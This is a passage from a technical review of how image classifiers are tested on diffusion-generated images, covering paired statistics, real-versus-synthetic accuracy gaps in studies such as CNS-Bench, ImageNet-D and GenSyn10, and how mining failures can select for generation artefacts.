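Accuracy is 80% on the null edits and 74% in snow. The 440 photographs with the same outcome in both versions say nothing about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 60. If snow made no difference, about 30 of them should fall on each side. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum:

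(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

A value this large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. If the tester ignored the pairing between the two sets, the same 6-point drop would occur by chance about 2% of the time, which is much weaker evidence. When very few answers change, an exact version of the test, based on coin-toss probabilities, is safer.

The tester should also make the same table for the originals and the null edits, and report how many answers changed in each direction. If 20 answers become wrong and 20 become right, McNemar's test shows no overall effect, but the pipeline has still changed 40 answers. An engineer who examines individual failures needs to know that, because any of those failures might have occurred without the snow.

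McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so several edits of one photograph cannot count as separate pairs. To account for this, the tester can resample whole photographs, together with all their edits, and recalculate the drop many times. For measures other than right and wrong, the tester can use a paired randomisation test, which repeatedly swaps the two conditions at random within pairs and checks how often the difference is as large as the one observed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* applied this test to the shift in the model's answer probabilities. Removing an object shifted them by 0.061 more than the null edit did, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.042 to 0.081.

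Pairing reduces random error but does not correct for a poorly matched control. If the snow edits contain guidance artefacts that the null edits lack, the measured effect of snow will include the effect of those artefacts in every pair, and adding more photographs will not remove it.

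## How differently do classifiers score on real and on unshifted synthetic images?

A null edit reconstructs a photograph, but an image generated from a prompt starts from random noise and has no original to reconstruct. Testers instead use a set of base synthetic images, without the shift, as the control. They measure the real-synthetic gap, which is the classifier's score on real images minus its score on the base synthetic images (*a* − *b* in the earlier equation). A positive gap means the classifier does worse on synthetic images.

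Base synthetic images are a looser control than null edits because they don't keep the scene of any photograph. The gap between real and synthetic scores therefore reflects unintended content changes and out-of-class images as well as artefacts. Published gaps run from about 25 points to about −21, and much of that range comes from how researchers assembled the two image sets.

### What the two sets must share

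Some ImageNet classes are much easier than others, so the real and synthetic sets need the same class list. *CNS-Bench* tested a ResNet-50 on generated images of its 100 chosen classes and of all 1,000. Accuracy on unshifted images was higher for the 100 classes than for all 1,000, but the average drop under snow and cartoon style was about the same. The classifier must also choose from the same number of class names for both sets, because choosing among 100 is easier than choosing among 1,000.

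A tester must use the same rule to decide what counts as a correct answer on real and synthetic images. The prompts also affect the comparison, because "a photo of a dog" tends to produce one dog in the middle of the picture, while real photographs often show a dog half hidden or at the edge. The tester can bring the content of the synthetic images closer to that of the photographs by writing the prompts from the photographs' captions.

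The real and synthetic image files also need to match. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) resized 10,000 ImageNet photographs to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and saved them as JPEGs at quality 95 to compare them with generated images. This equalises the pixel count and the last round of compression but not the level of detail, because enlarging a small photograph doesn't add detail.

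Measuring a small gap also requires many images. With 1,000 independent images in each set and accuracy near 80%, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 percentage points.

### From 25 points worse to 21 points better

Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. *How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (Borji, 2022) tested ten ImageNet classifiers on 1,862 images from two early commercial generators, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. *CNS-Bench* used Stable Diffusion, first with plain class names and then with learned class words. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured CLIP on a large pool of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) tested 17 classifiers on images from FLUX.2 [dev], HunyuanImage 3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, all released in late 2025.

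| Synthetic images | Classifier | Photographs | Synthetic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borji | ResNeXt-101 | 85.4% | about 60% | about 25 |
| *CNS-Bench*, plain class names | ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 68% | 12 |
| *CNS-Bench*, learned words | ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 74% | 6 |
| *CNS-Bench*, learned words, filtered | ResNet-50 | 80.2% | 91% | −11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, varied backgrounds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.6% | 95.8% | −21 |
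| Khan and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 85.0% | 9.1 |
| Khan and colleagues | Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% | 2.0 |

Khan and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR-10, and the others used ImageNet.

The largest gap, which is also the oldest, is the least informative about artefacts because Borji's image set contains many unrecorded shifts. Borji collected the images from Twitter posts and Google searches and kept those that looked good and that people could recognise. People tend to post striking pictures, and Borji reports that the classifiers often failed on drawings, unusual objects and scenes containing more than the labelled object.

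The scoring rule distorts the result further. Borji used 17 broad categories and accepted an answer if the category's name appeared among the words of the predicted class, so "wall clock" counted as correct for a clock. Borji considered this generous to the classifiers, which it is for clocks but not for kites, the hardest category. The networks took the kites for parachutes, balloons and umbrellas. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, and ImageNet has no class for the toy, so a classifier could be marked correct only if it labelled the toy as the bird. The second hardest category was "turtle", where a strict word match would reject the ImageNet turtle classes "loggerhead" and "terrapin".

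These faults don't explain the whole gap. Even if the best classifier failed on every kite, dropping the category would raise its average only from about 60% to about 64%. Borji concedes that the results can't show whether the gap comes from faulty images or from classifiers that generalise badly, but thinks looking at the pictures supports the second explanation.

CLIP's 95.8% is the more surprising figure because each image in the pool paired an object with one of 468 backgrounds, as in "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP also scored 94.0% on objects with odd textures and 93.8% on objects made of odd materials. On ObjectNet, which contains photographs of real household objects in varied settings, it scored 66.9%. Unusual conditions went with lower accuracy on the photographs, but CLIP still scored far higher on the generated images than on ImageNet.

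If CLIP chose from 113 class names on the pool and 1,000 on ImageNet, the shorter list could account for a good share of the 21-point difference. Zhang and colleagues don't state how many names it chose from on the pool. The pool's images cover the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. The ImageNet score probably covers the same 113, because they give ResNet-18 only 57% on ImageNet, while *CNS-Bench* reports 71.5% for all 1,000 classes, and differences in training rarely lower a score that much.

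The prompts are another likely cause. Stable Diffusion 2.1 converts its prompts with a text encoder of the CLIP type. The generator therefore drew each backpack to fit the word "backpack" in much the same way as the classifier later matched pictures to "A photo of a backpack". (The much lower scores that made ImageNet-D known come from a later step, which kept only images that several classifiers had got wrong.)

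The *CNS-Bench* rows show how much the selection of images and classes can affect accuracy. With learned class words in both cases, ResNet-50 scored 74% in one row, 6 points lower than on photographs, and 91% in another, 11 points higher. The 91% was measured on 100 classes that are easier than average, using only images that passed an automatic filter for out-of-class images. The filter kept fewer than half of the generated images. The 68% and 74% come from 100 randomly selected classes, and the paper gives no accuracy on photographs of those classes alone, so their gaps of 12 and 6 points are rough estimates.

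### Current generators

The clearest recent figures come from Khan and colleagues, who generated 60,000 images of CIFAR-10's ten classes at 512 × 512 pixels and shrank them to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32. They set aside 10,000 for testing, the same number as in CIFAR-10's own test set. All 17 classifiers scored lower on the synthetic images than on the real ones, by 1.8 to 9.1 points. With test sets this large, the standard error of each gap is about half a point or less.

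The size of the gap depended heavily on how the classifier was trained.

| Classifier | Pretrained on ImageNet? | CIFAR-10 photographs | Synthetic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 93.7% | 84.7% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 97.7% | 95.6% | 2.1 |
| DenseNet-169 | No | 94.1% | 86.0% | 8.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | Yes | 96.1% | 94.2% | 1.9 |
| ViT-Base | Yes | 95.0% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
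| MNASNet | Yes | 81.7% | 74.3% | 7.4 |

Khan and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture, noting that transformers and modern hybrids generally beat older CNNs, but the pairs in the table suggest that earlier training may explain them instead. DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 differ mainly in depth, yet one has a gap four times as large as the other. Across the whole experiment, the seven networks trained only on CIFAR-10 had an average gap of 8.1 points, while the ten first trained on ImageNet or a larger version of it averaged 3.0. MNASNet is the exception among the ten. A tester therefore can't rely on a gap measured on another classifier, even one with nearly the same architecture.

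Artefacts on a fine pixel grid can hardly explain these gaps. Shrinking the images sixteenfold reduces each repeat of a 16-pixel pattern to a single pixel, and the Lanczos resampling used here smooths such patterns away. Broader differences in texture can remain after shrinking. Khan and colleagues believe the synthetic images have smoother textures than the photographs, which contain natural noise.

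Image content is at least as plausible a cause of the gap as generation artefacts. A program built each prompt from the class name, a subtype, an action, a camera angle, the lighting and one of 14 settings, and it added a difficulty such as partial occlusion or slight motion blur to a fifth of the prompts. Every class used the same 14 settings, which include a parking lot, a backyard and a forest clearing but not open sky or open sea, so a prompt could place a cargo ship in a parking lot. Ships and aeroplanes in photographs usually have water or sky behind them, so part of the measured gap may be ordinary sensitivity to background. Some images also showed the wrong object. HunyuanImage sometimes drew bulls when prompted for bullfrogs, until the group added scientific names to the prompts and generated those images again.

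### Why an easier set can hide a weakness

A negative gap is still a problem, because a set of images that is too easy shrinks the drop in accuracy that a shift causes. An image's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class, and the classifier is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose that margins follow a bell curve and that snow lowers every margin by half a standard deviation.

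| Accuracy without snow | Accuracy with snow | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 |
| 75% | 56.9% | 18.1 |
| 10% | 3.7% | 6.3 |

Snow lowers the margins by the same amount in every row. When accuracy starts at 95%, most images have large enough margins to stay correctly classified, but when it starts at 75%, many more are close to the boundary. A tester whose synthetic images start at 95% would therefore report a drop of 7.6 points, although the same weakness lowers accuracy by 18.1 points on photographs that start at 75%. The bottom row is like the empty plates, where accuracy was too low to fall much.

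Under these assumptions, the tester can undo the distortion by converting each accuracy to the matching point on the bell curve. These points are 1.64 and 1.14 for the top row and 0.67 and 0.17 for the middle row, a difference of 0.5 in each. But real margins may not follow a bell curve, and snow may hurt difficult images more than easy ones, so it is safer to make the base images about as hard as the photographs before adding the shift.

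Easy images can also erase known differences between classifiers. *CNS-Bench* lists accuracy on the filtered, unshifted images and on all of ImageNet's validation photographs:

| Classifier | ImageNet photographs | Base synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 71.5% | 90% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.7% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 93% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.0% | 81% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 87% |

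ResNet-152 scores 10 points higher than ResNet-18 on photographs but 1 point lower on the synthetic images. The easier classes account for some of this change in the gap, but a set on which the two networks score about the same cannot show what makes the larger one better.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found synthetic images easier to classify when they trained networks on synthetic images and tested them on new images from the same generator. For 12 of the 13 generators, the network scored higher than the 73.0% achieved by a network trained and tested on photographs. The "turbo" versions of two generators, which need only a few denoising steps, produced easier images than the slower versions. Networks scored 83.2% on images from SDXL and 99.2% on those from SDXL Turbo, and 77.6% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 97.6% on those from its turbo version.

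These scores don't predict how a classifier trained on photographs will do. A network trained on SDXL Turbo's images can learn that the generator puts every kettle on the same sort of table, a shortcut that a network trained on photographs has never learned. The positive gaps with current generators in *GenSyn10* are compatible with this. They may also reflect the prompts. Khan and colleagues asked for varied settings and angles, whereas a generator given only a class name can produce its most typical picture.

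### What learned class words can change

Textual inversion, the technique behind the learned words of Vendrow and colleagues, makes the content of the base images more like that of the photographs. For each class, the program searches for the vector *v* that minimises

average of ‖*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*ₜ, *t*, *v*)‖²

Here *z*ₜ is the latent of a photograph from that class with noise *ε* added, *t* is the noise level, and *ε̂* is the network's prediction of the noise. To predict the noise well, the network has to separate it from the underlying picture. If a class's photographs usually show plates with food, a vector that represents plates with food therefore leads to smaller errors than one that represents empty plates. As a result, the search finds a vector that represents the class as it appears in ImageNet's photographs.

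In *CNS-Bench*, learned words raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74% and lowered the FID from 33.8 to 27.1, so the images became easier to classify and statistically closer to ImageNet. The test used 200 images of 100 randomly selected classes, which presumably means 200 per class, since 200 images in total would be too few for an FID this low. The average gain of 6 points is much smaller than the gain for plates, where a learned word raised accuracy from near zero to 90%, so the plain name was probably adequate for most classes and badly wrong for a few.

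Most of those 6 points are probably due to content, because the denoising network and the decoder stay the same and the decoder still leaves its marks on every image. But the search includes low noise levels, at which the network predicts fine texture, so the vector can also capture the blur, grain or poor lighting of ordinary snapshots.

A tester who wants to divide up the gap can measure four accuracies on the same classes. The figures here are invented:

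| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs | 80% |
| Photographs after the autoencoder | 79% |
| Generated with learned words | 74% |
| Generated with plain class names | 68% |

The autoencoder causes the first drop, of 1 point. The last drop, of 6 points, comes mostly from problems with content that the learned words corrected. The 5-point drop between them is harder to attribute and could come from textures that the denoiser draws badly, from out-of-class images, or from content that the learned word failed to capture. Each learned word is a single vector that represents a whole class, so it can encode that plates usually hold food but can't capture much of the full range of meals and table settings.

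Published figures don't allow this calculation for any one generator and class list. The null edits described earlier usually lowered ImageNet classifiers' scores by less than 2 points, which suggests that processing accounts for less of a 12-point gap than content does. But a null edit starts from a photograph, so these results may understate the effect of the textures that the denoiser adds when it starts from only a prompt.

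Generators differ in more than their decoders. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* trained a ResNet-50 to tell images from several text-to-image models apart, and it reached 100% accuracy. Passing the images through an autoencoder made essentially no difference, and neither did cutting them into large patches and shuffling the patches. The extra round of decoding should have weakened the decoders' marks, and shuffling should have disrupted the overall layout, so neither was probably the main cue. The models evidently also differ in what they draw within each patch, or in broader texture and colour.

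### Comparing an image with its own unshifted version

Comparing average accuracies on two separate sets of images leaves a lot of chance variation, because the snowy foxes and the plain foxes are different foxes in different places. Changing the prompt from "a picture of a fox" to "a picture of a fox in snow" doesn't fix this, even with the same starting noise, because the new words can rearrange the whole scene. *CNS-Bench* instead gives each shift a slider, so the tester can compare a generated fox with the same fox in more and more snow.

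The slider is a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers that the program adds to the network's weights:

*θ*\* = *θ* + *s* × *θ*(LoRA)

The original weights are *θ*, and *s* sets the strength of the shift. At *s* = 0 the adapter has no effect and the program produces the base synthetic image. Training aims for

*p*\*(image | fox) ∝ *p*(image | fox) × *p*(image | fox in snow)^*η*

so the adapted network, asked for a fox, favours images that are also likely for a fox in snow. The constant *η* sets how strongly. Noise predictions correspond to slopes of the logarithm of these probabilities, which turns the multiplication into an addition of two noise predictions, and the adapter learns to reproduce the sum. The group trained one adapter for each of 100 classes and 14 shifts, 1,400 in all, at a cost of about 2,000 hours of GPU time. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon or pencil sketch, and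 six are weather conditions.

To preserve the layout, the program leaves the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when outlines form, then switches it on for the rest. With the starting noise fixed, the images at *s* = 0, 0.5, 1 and so on mostly keep the same animal in the same place.

The method also yields a failure point for each image, the lowest value of *s* at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually with snow, whereas many occurred together around *s* = 1.5 with cartoon style. *CNS-Bench* suggests that classifiers may start answering "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. That answer is arguably correct, so some of the failures would come from how the images are labelled.

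The results for ResNet-50, averaged over all 14 shifts, can be set beside a small study in which people judged whether the shift was clearly visible:

| Slider strength | Shift clearly visible | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 85% |
| 2.0 | 76% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 72% |

Accuracy barely changes until people can see the shift, which is some evidence against invisible artefacts as the main cause. If the adapter had disturbed fine texture enough to affect the classifier, accuracy might have dropped at low strengths, before any snow appeared. But any distortion from the adapter also grows with *s*. At 2.5, both the snow and the disruption to the network's normal behaviour are greatest, and the base image has neither. Comparing an image with its own unshifted version therefore controls for differences between scenes but not for artefacts that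 appear with the shift. A useful control would be an adapter for something irrelevant to the class, run at the same strength.

Applying a shift can also change other content in the image. The training is meant to capture what accompanies snow in the real world for each class, so a slider for snow may add bare trees or a grey sky as well. The paper acknowledges that "failures cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept", which it attributes to biases in CLIP's training data, and that the difference between real and synthetic images may bias the results.

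### Equal scores, different mistakes

Synthetic images could be a poor substitute for real ones even if the average gap were zero, because the classifier could do better on some classes and worse on others. Borji's best classifier averaged about 60%, but Borji reports near-perfect scores for some categories and scores below 40% for five. A tester should therefore check the gap for each class, since images in a class far from the average are likely to show the wrong content, as with the plates.

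Even within a class, equal accuracy says nothing about which images fail. Suppose that a tester recreates 1,000 photographs from their captions, and that the classifier scores 80% on both the photographs and the copies. Two very different patterns fit these scores:

| Invented results for 1,000 pairs | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both | 800 | 640 |
| Wrong only on the photograph | 0 | 160 |
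| Wrong only on the copy | 0 | 160 |
| Wrong on both | 200 | 40 |

In the left column, every failure on a copy also occurs on its photograph. In the right column, only 40 of 200 do, so an engineer studying the failed copies would spend most of the time on failures that don't occur on the matching photographs.

In the recreation study by Odunlami and colleagues, each synthetic copy comes from the caption of a known photograph, so a network's results on the two could be compared image by image. The published comparison is between averages. It gives a squared correlation of up to 0.92 between the networks' overall error rates on synthetic test images and on real ones. This doesn't show whether a network fails on the same animals in both sets, or whether the gap between its error rates is small. The correlation would be perfect even if every network made exactly three times as many mistakes on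 photographs. Odunlami and colleagues read the result as a guide to the direction and rough size of the real error, but still call synthetic test error an unreliable proxy for real performance.

They also prove that if photographs and synthetic images never coincide, a sufficiently flexible network can be almost optimal on the synthetic images and almost as wrong as possible on the photographs. Measurements on synthetic images alone cannot reveal this failure. It can occur however small the Wasserstein distance is between the two sets, which is the average distance one would have to move the images of one set to turn it into the other. FID is a distance of this type, so a fall from 33.8 to 27.1 does not limit how differently a classifier can perform on the two sets.

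A guarantee is possible again if neither the classifier's output nor the true probability of each label can change quickly between similar images. A correct answer on a synthetic image then extends to every photograph within a certain distance of it, and the classifier's excess error on photographs is at most the share of them that are not within that distance of any correctly classified synthetic image. To apply this to a real classifier, a tester would need to know how quickly both quantities can change and how far the photographs are from the synthetic images, which can't be measured without photographs.

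## Does searching for failures also select for artefacts?

The comparisons so far have used every image a generator produced, or every image that passed a content check. Many test sets instead keep only the images that a classifier got wrong, because most generated images are easy and reveal few weaknesses. This selection raises the share of images with any property that causes failure, so an artefact can be too rare to affect average accuracy much and still be common in the test set.

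### How selection changes the mixture

In this invented example, a generator makes 10,000 images, and 2% of them carry a harmful artefact.

| Invented figures | Images | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the artefact | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Without the artefact | 9,800 | 3% | 294 |
| All | 10,000 | 4.1% | 414 |

Only 2% of the images have the artefact, but they make up 29% of the failures. The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

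odds among failures = odds among all images × (failure rate with artefact ÷ failure rate without)

There are about 49 clean images for every image with the artefact. The artefact makes failure 20 times as likely, so there are about 20 failures with the artefact for every 49 without it.

The artefact has little effect on average accuracy. Without it, the classifier would have failed on about 3% of all the images instead of 4.1%. A tester who measured that 1.1-point loss with a null edit might reasonably call it negligible, but an engineer who looks only at the failures would see the artefact in nearly one image in three.

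The share of failures caused by artefacts also grows as classifiers improve. If the failure rate on clean images fell from 3% to 1% and the artefact stayed just as harmful, artefacts would account for 55% of them.

Searching for failures favours out-of-class images most, because a good classifier "fails" on nearly all of them. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, checked 2,000 images from Google's Imagen, ten for each of 200 classes, and found that 1.45% showed an object from the wrong family of classes. A ResNet-50 they tested on plain images of Persian cats, flies and crayfish made serious errors on only 0.11% to 0.93% of them. The rate of wrong objects for these three classes may be lower than the 1.45% average. But when real errors are this rare, wrong objects could make up much of a collection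 of failures unless someone removes them.

Researchers have measured a similar effect in language models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed existing test questions that simple classifiers, built on a chosen model's internal representations, answered correctly. They repeated this with 18 models. On one set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Five people had labelled each question, and they agreed less on the questions that remained, especially when the filtering model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those questions were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy on the filtered set does not distinguish between these.

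### How ImageNet-D chose its images

To build ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues first generated the pool described earlier, which covers 61,811 combinations of an object class with a background, texture or material. These images were easy for CLIP, so the team then searched the pool for hard ones. They ran four surrogate models, which stand in for the unknown models that others will test later, and kept the images that all four got wrong. Three surrogates were versions of CLIP, and the fourth was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Finally, people checked the remaining images.

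ImageNet-D has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material. The paper doesn't state the size of the pool, but a later experiment used 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. If those came from the same pool, at most about 4% of it ended up in the final set.

Graduate students did the first round of the human check. Crowd workers then judged a sample, with ten workers per image, and agreed 91% of the time. They answered two questions: whether they could recognise the named object, and whether the object could serve as one. They were told to expect rare backgrounds, textures, materials or styles. These questions are sensible for removing out-of-class images, but they don't cover artefacts. A worker could truthfully answer yes to both for a ladle with a waxy surface and a slightly melted handle, and no worker could see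 a fault in the frequency spectrum.

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 72.1% on ImageNet and 12.0% on ImageNet-D. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs, while the ImageNet-D images were chosen for being hard, so the 60-point drop does not measure the effect of unusual backgrounds.

### What shared failures can and cannot rule out

Requiring several models to fail removes some artefacts. If a faint pattern misleads only one of four networks, the other three will usually classify the image correctly, and the image is excluded. But the rule keeps any artefact that misleads all four. In the invented example, suppose that four classifiers had the same failure rates and made their errors independently. They would all fail on about 26 of the 200 images with the artefact, and on fewer than one of the 9,800 without it. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult scenes, so the effect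 would be much weaker, but requiring agreement can still increase the share of selected images that contain artefacts.

Different classifiers may well respond to the same artefact because they learned mostly from photographs, so a malformed handle is unfamiliar to all of them. The surrogates are also less varied than their number suggests, since the three CLIP models learned from the same collection of captioned images. LLaVa, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested afterwards as new, uses one of the surrogates, CLIP ViT-L/14, as its image encoder.

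Testing whether failures transfer to other models has the same limitation. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them, and models that had first trained on a larger dataset failed on 39% to 53%. The failures are therefore not specific to one network, but images that don't show the intended class and badly drawn objects would transfer too.

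Zhang and colleagues made a more useful comparison by applying the same selection to real photographs. They collected the ImageNet photographs that all the surrogates got wrong and tested three other models on them.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Shared failures among photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
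| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

LLaVa and MiniGPT-4 give written answers to questions about images. They had to choose between the correct class and one wrong class, so guessing would score 50%, and their figures aren't comparable with CLIP's.

For CLIP ViT-B/16, selection alone cut accuracy by 57 points on real photographs, while ImageNet-D cut it by 46. A low score on a mined set is therefore not evidence of artefacts or of a special weakness to odd backgrounds.

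The comparison does not show why the models failed on either set. Some of the photographs probably have wrong or ambiguous labels, which ImageNet is known to contain, and the paper does not describe a human check of them like the one for ImageNet-D. These labels could explain why the photographs look harder. Even if the scores had been identical, the failures could have come from bad labels in the photographs and poorly generated images in ImageNet-D.

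Robust training doesn't settle what causes the failures on ImageNet-D. In *ImageNet-E*, AugMix roughly halved the accuracy ResNet-50 lost from the null edit, and it also reduced the loss from busier backgrounds. Yet on ImageNet-D, ResNet-50 did slightly worse with AugMix than with standard training, at 8.75% accuracy against 10.22%. If this result counts against faint artefacts as the main cause, it counts against background too.

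### Fine-tuning as a diagnostic

If a network improves on ImageNet-D after training on generated images, the kind of improvement may indicate what was wrong before. Zhang and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet for 90 rounds and trained it for ten more, with different extra images mixed in. The synthetic images were easy ones that the surrogates had classified correctly. Each class had as many extra photographs as synthetic images.

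| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| 111,098 ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| 111,098 easy synthetic images | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on the synthetic images raised accuracy by 19.26 points on ImageNet-D and by 4.61 points on ObjectNet's real photographs. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that generated images with varied pairs of objects and settings can make a network more robust. On that reading, the network had rarely been trained on images of a backpack in a wheat field, learned from the new images that backpacks can appear there, and applied some of what it learned to real photographs.

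Alternatively, the network may have adapted to the generator. It may have learned how Stable Diffusion 2.1 renders leather and metal, or what shape it usually gives a ladle. Either would help on ImageNet-D, which comes from the same generator, but much less on photographs.

The table suggests, though not conclusively, that adaptation is the larger part. The fair baseline is the network trained on extra photographs, because it had as much additional training on the 113 classes. Compared with that network, the one trained on synthetic images scored 17.5 points higher on ImageNet-D but only 1.3 points higher on ObjectNet. Most of the 4.61-point gain on real photographs therefore came from extra training on those classes. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to know how much of the remaining 1.3 points is due to chance.

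However, ObjectNet is an imperfect test of the first reading because it shows objects in people's homes, not in wheat fields or on badminton courts. A network could learn a lot about objects outdoors and still improve little on ObjectNet.

Training on the same number of images, from the same generator and in the same classes, but with each object in an ordinary setting, such as a ladle in a kitchen, would separate the two explanations. If accuracy on ImageNet-D still rose to about 28%, familiarity with the generator would explain the gain, but if accuracy stayed near 10%, the new pairs would explain it. Another run could use ImageNet photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to isolate any gain that comes from the autoencoder's artefacts.

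Wiles and colleagues ran a more extreme version of the experiment, in which they trained the network on the failures themselves. They had collected 9,536 images that a vision transformer got wrong, and they mixed 80% of these into its ImageNet training. Accuracy on the remaining 20% rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. Because the training and test images came from the same generator and the same selection, the network may have learned either to handle confusing backgrounds or what Imagen's pictures of each class look like. The paper presents the training as a defence against misuse of generated images, and the distinction matters less for that purpose.

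### Searching for images that fail

Selection is limited to images that a generator has already made, whereas a search-based test generator keeps changing an image until the classifier fails. Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, object that many studies of such tools focus on producing failures without adequately considering image quality.

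Maryam and colleagues compared three kinds of generator inside one search program. Besides diffusion models they tested GANs and variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older type that decodes an image from a short list of numbers. The search begins with a latent whose image the classifier gets right, and makes 25 slightly different copies. It scores each copy by

fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class

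A negative score means the classifier has changed its answer, so the search stops. Otherwise, the search keeps the ten copies with the lowest scores, combines parts of them, adds more random noise and tries again, up to 250 times. If the best score stops improving, it makes bigger changes.

This score does not distinguish a fair test from a broken image. The search can lower it by finding a view of a teddy bear that the classifier handles badly, by turning the bear into a dog, or by distorting its face, and it follows whichever works fastest. The program keeps every number in the latent within the range seen in training, which Maryam and colleagues found essential for recognisable images. But numbers that are each in range can still form an unlikely combination.

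In surveys, 364 people judged the results. An image counted as valid if both of its raters placed it in the subject area of the test, even if it had lost its label. The table gives the results of searches with small changes. The last column is the share of all failures that were valid and kept their label.

| Test | Generator | Failures | Valid | Valid with label kept | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
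| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 32 | 17 | 5 | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 46 | 21 | 4 | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 78 | 47 | 29 | 37% |
| Teddy bear | VAE | 14 | 11 | 9 | 64% |
| Teddy bear | GAN | 85 | 63 | 23 | 27% |
| Teddy bear | Diffusion | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Pizza | VAE | 25 | 23 | 21 | 84% |
| Pizza | GAN | 87 | 77 | 36 | 41% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |

The diffusion model produced the most usable failures in all three tests. The VAE's high percentages for teddy bears and pizza are based on few starting images, because the classifier recognised only 14 and 25 of the VAE's 100, respectively. The diffusion model did badly on simpler pictures. In a search with larger changes on photographs of house numbers, only 4 of its 95 failures were usable.

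The number of failures measures how persistent the search is, and is very weak evidence about the classifier. With larger changes, the diffusion search turned all 87 correctly classified teddy bears into failures, after fewer than seven rounds on average. This does not show that the classifier fails on all teddy bears.

Even the usable failures may depend on artefacts, since the raters only said what each image showed. Two people can clearly see a pizza in an image that the classifier gets wrong because of a texture the search found by trial and error.

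Some newer methods restrict where the search can go. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) pulls GAN latents towards the average, where images tend to be more typical. Mixing latents in a controlled way found more failures than restricting them randomly, and the images were also more varied and more often valid, so a search can find more failures without producing fewer valid images. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) moves each starting image towards examples of other classes and reports that many of the resulting images stay close to the original in a network's representation. This closeness is evidence against large changes in content, but weaker evidence that the original label still applies, because moving an image towards another class is also a direct way to blend two objects.

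### Fewer visible distortions

HyNeA, the method introduced in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, replaces random changes with directed ones. It generates a starting image and attaches a trainable copy of some of the diffusion model's layers to the frozen original. It then adjusts the copy to reduce

loss = pixel distance from the starting image + cross-entropy towards a chosen wrong class

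Cross-entropy is a standard training measure that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the chosen class. The program calculates which way to adjust each weight by tracing that weight's effect through the diffusion model and the classifier, so it needs access to the internals of both.

The paper compares HyNeA with Mimicry, which blends latents in a GAN, and with GIFTbench, the diffusion search from Maryam and colleagues. MS-SSIM measures how much of an image's structure is preserved, and identical images score 1. The two distance measures in the table are for one ImageNet classifier, a WideResNet-50.

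| | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label kept, according to people | 79% | 29% | 46% |
| Realism, from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| MS-SSIM (higher is closer) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| LPIPS (lower is closer) | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

HyNeA's images were clearly less distorted, and it made the classifier fail every time. However, the figures from human raters are rough because they come from 20 valid survey responses with only fair agreement. GIFTbench covered just two of the ten classes, so its 46% is based on four images. About a fifth of the judgements on HyNeA's images did not confirm the label, so a tester would still need to check the images.

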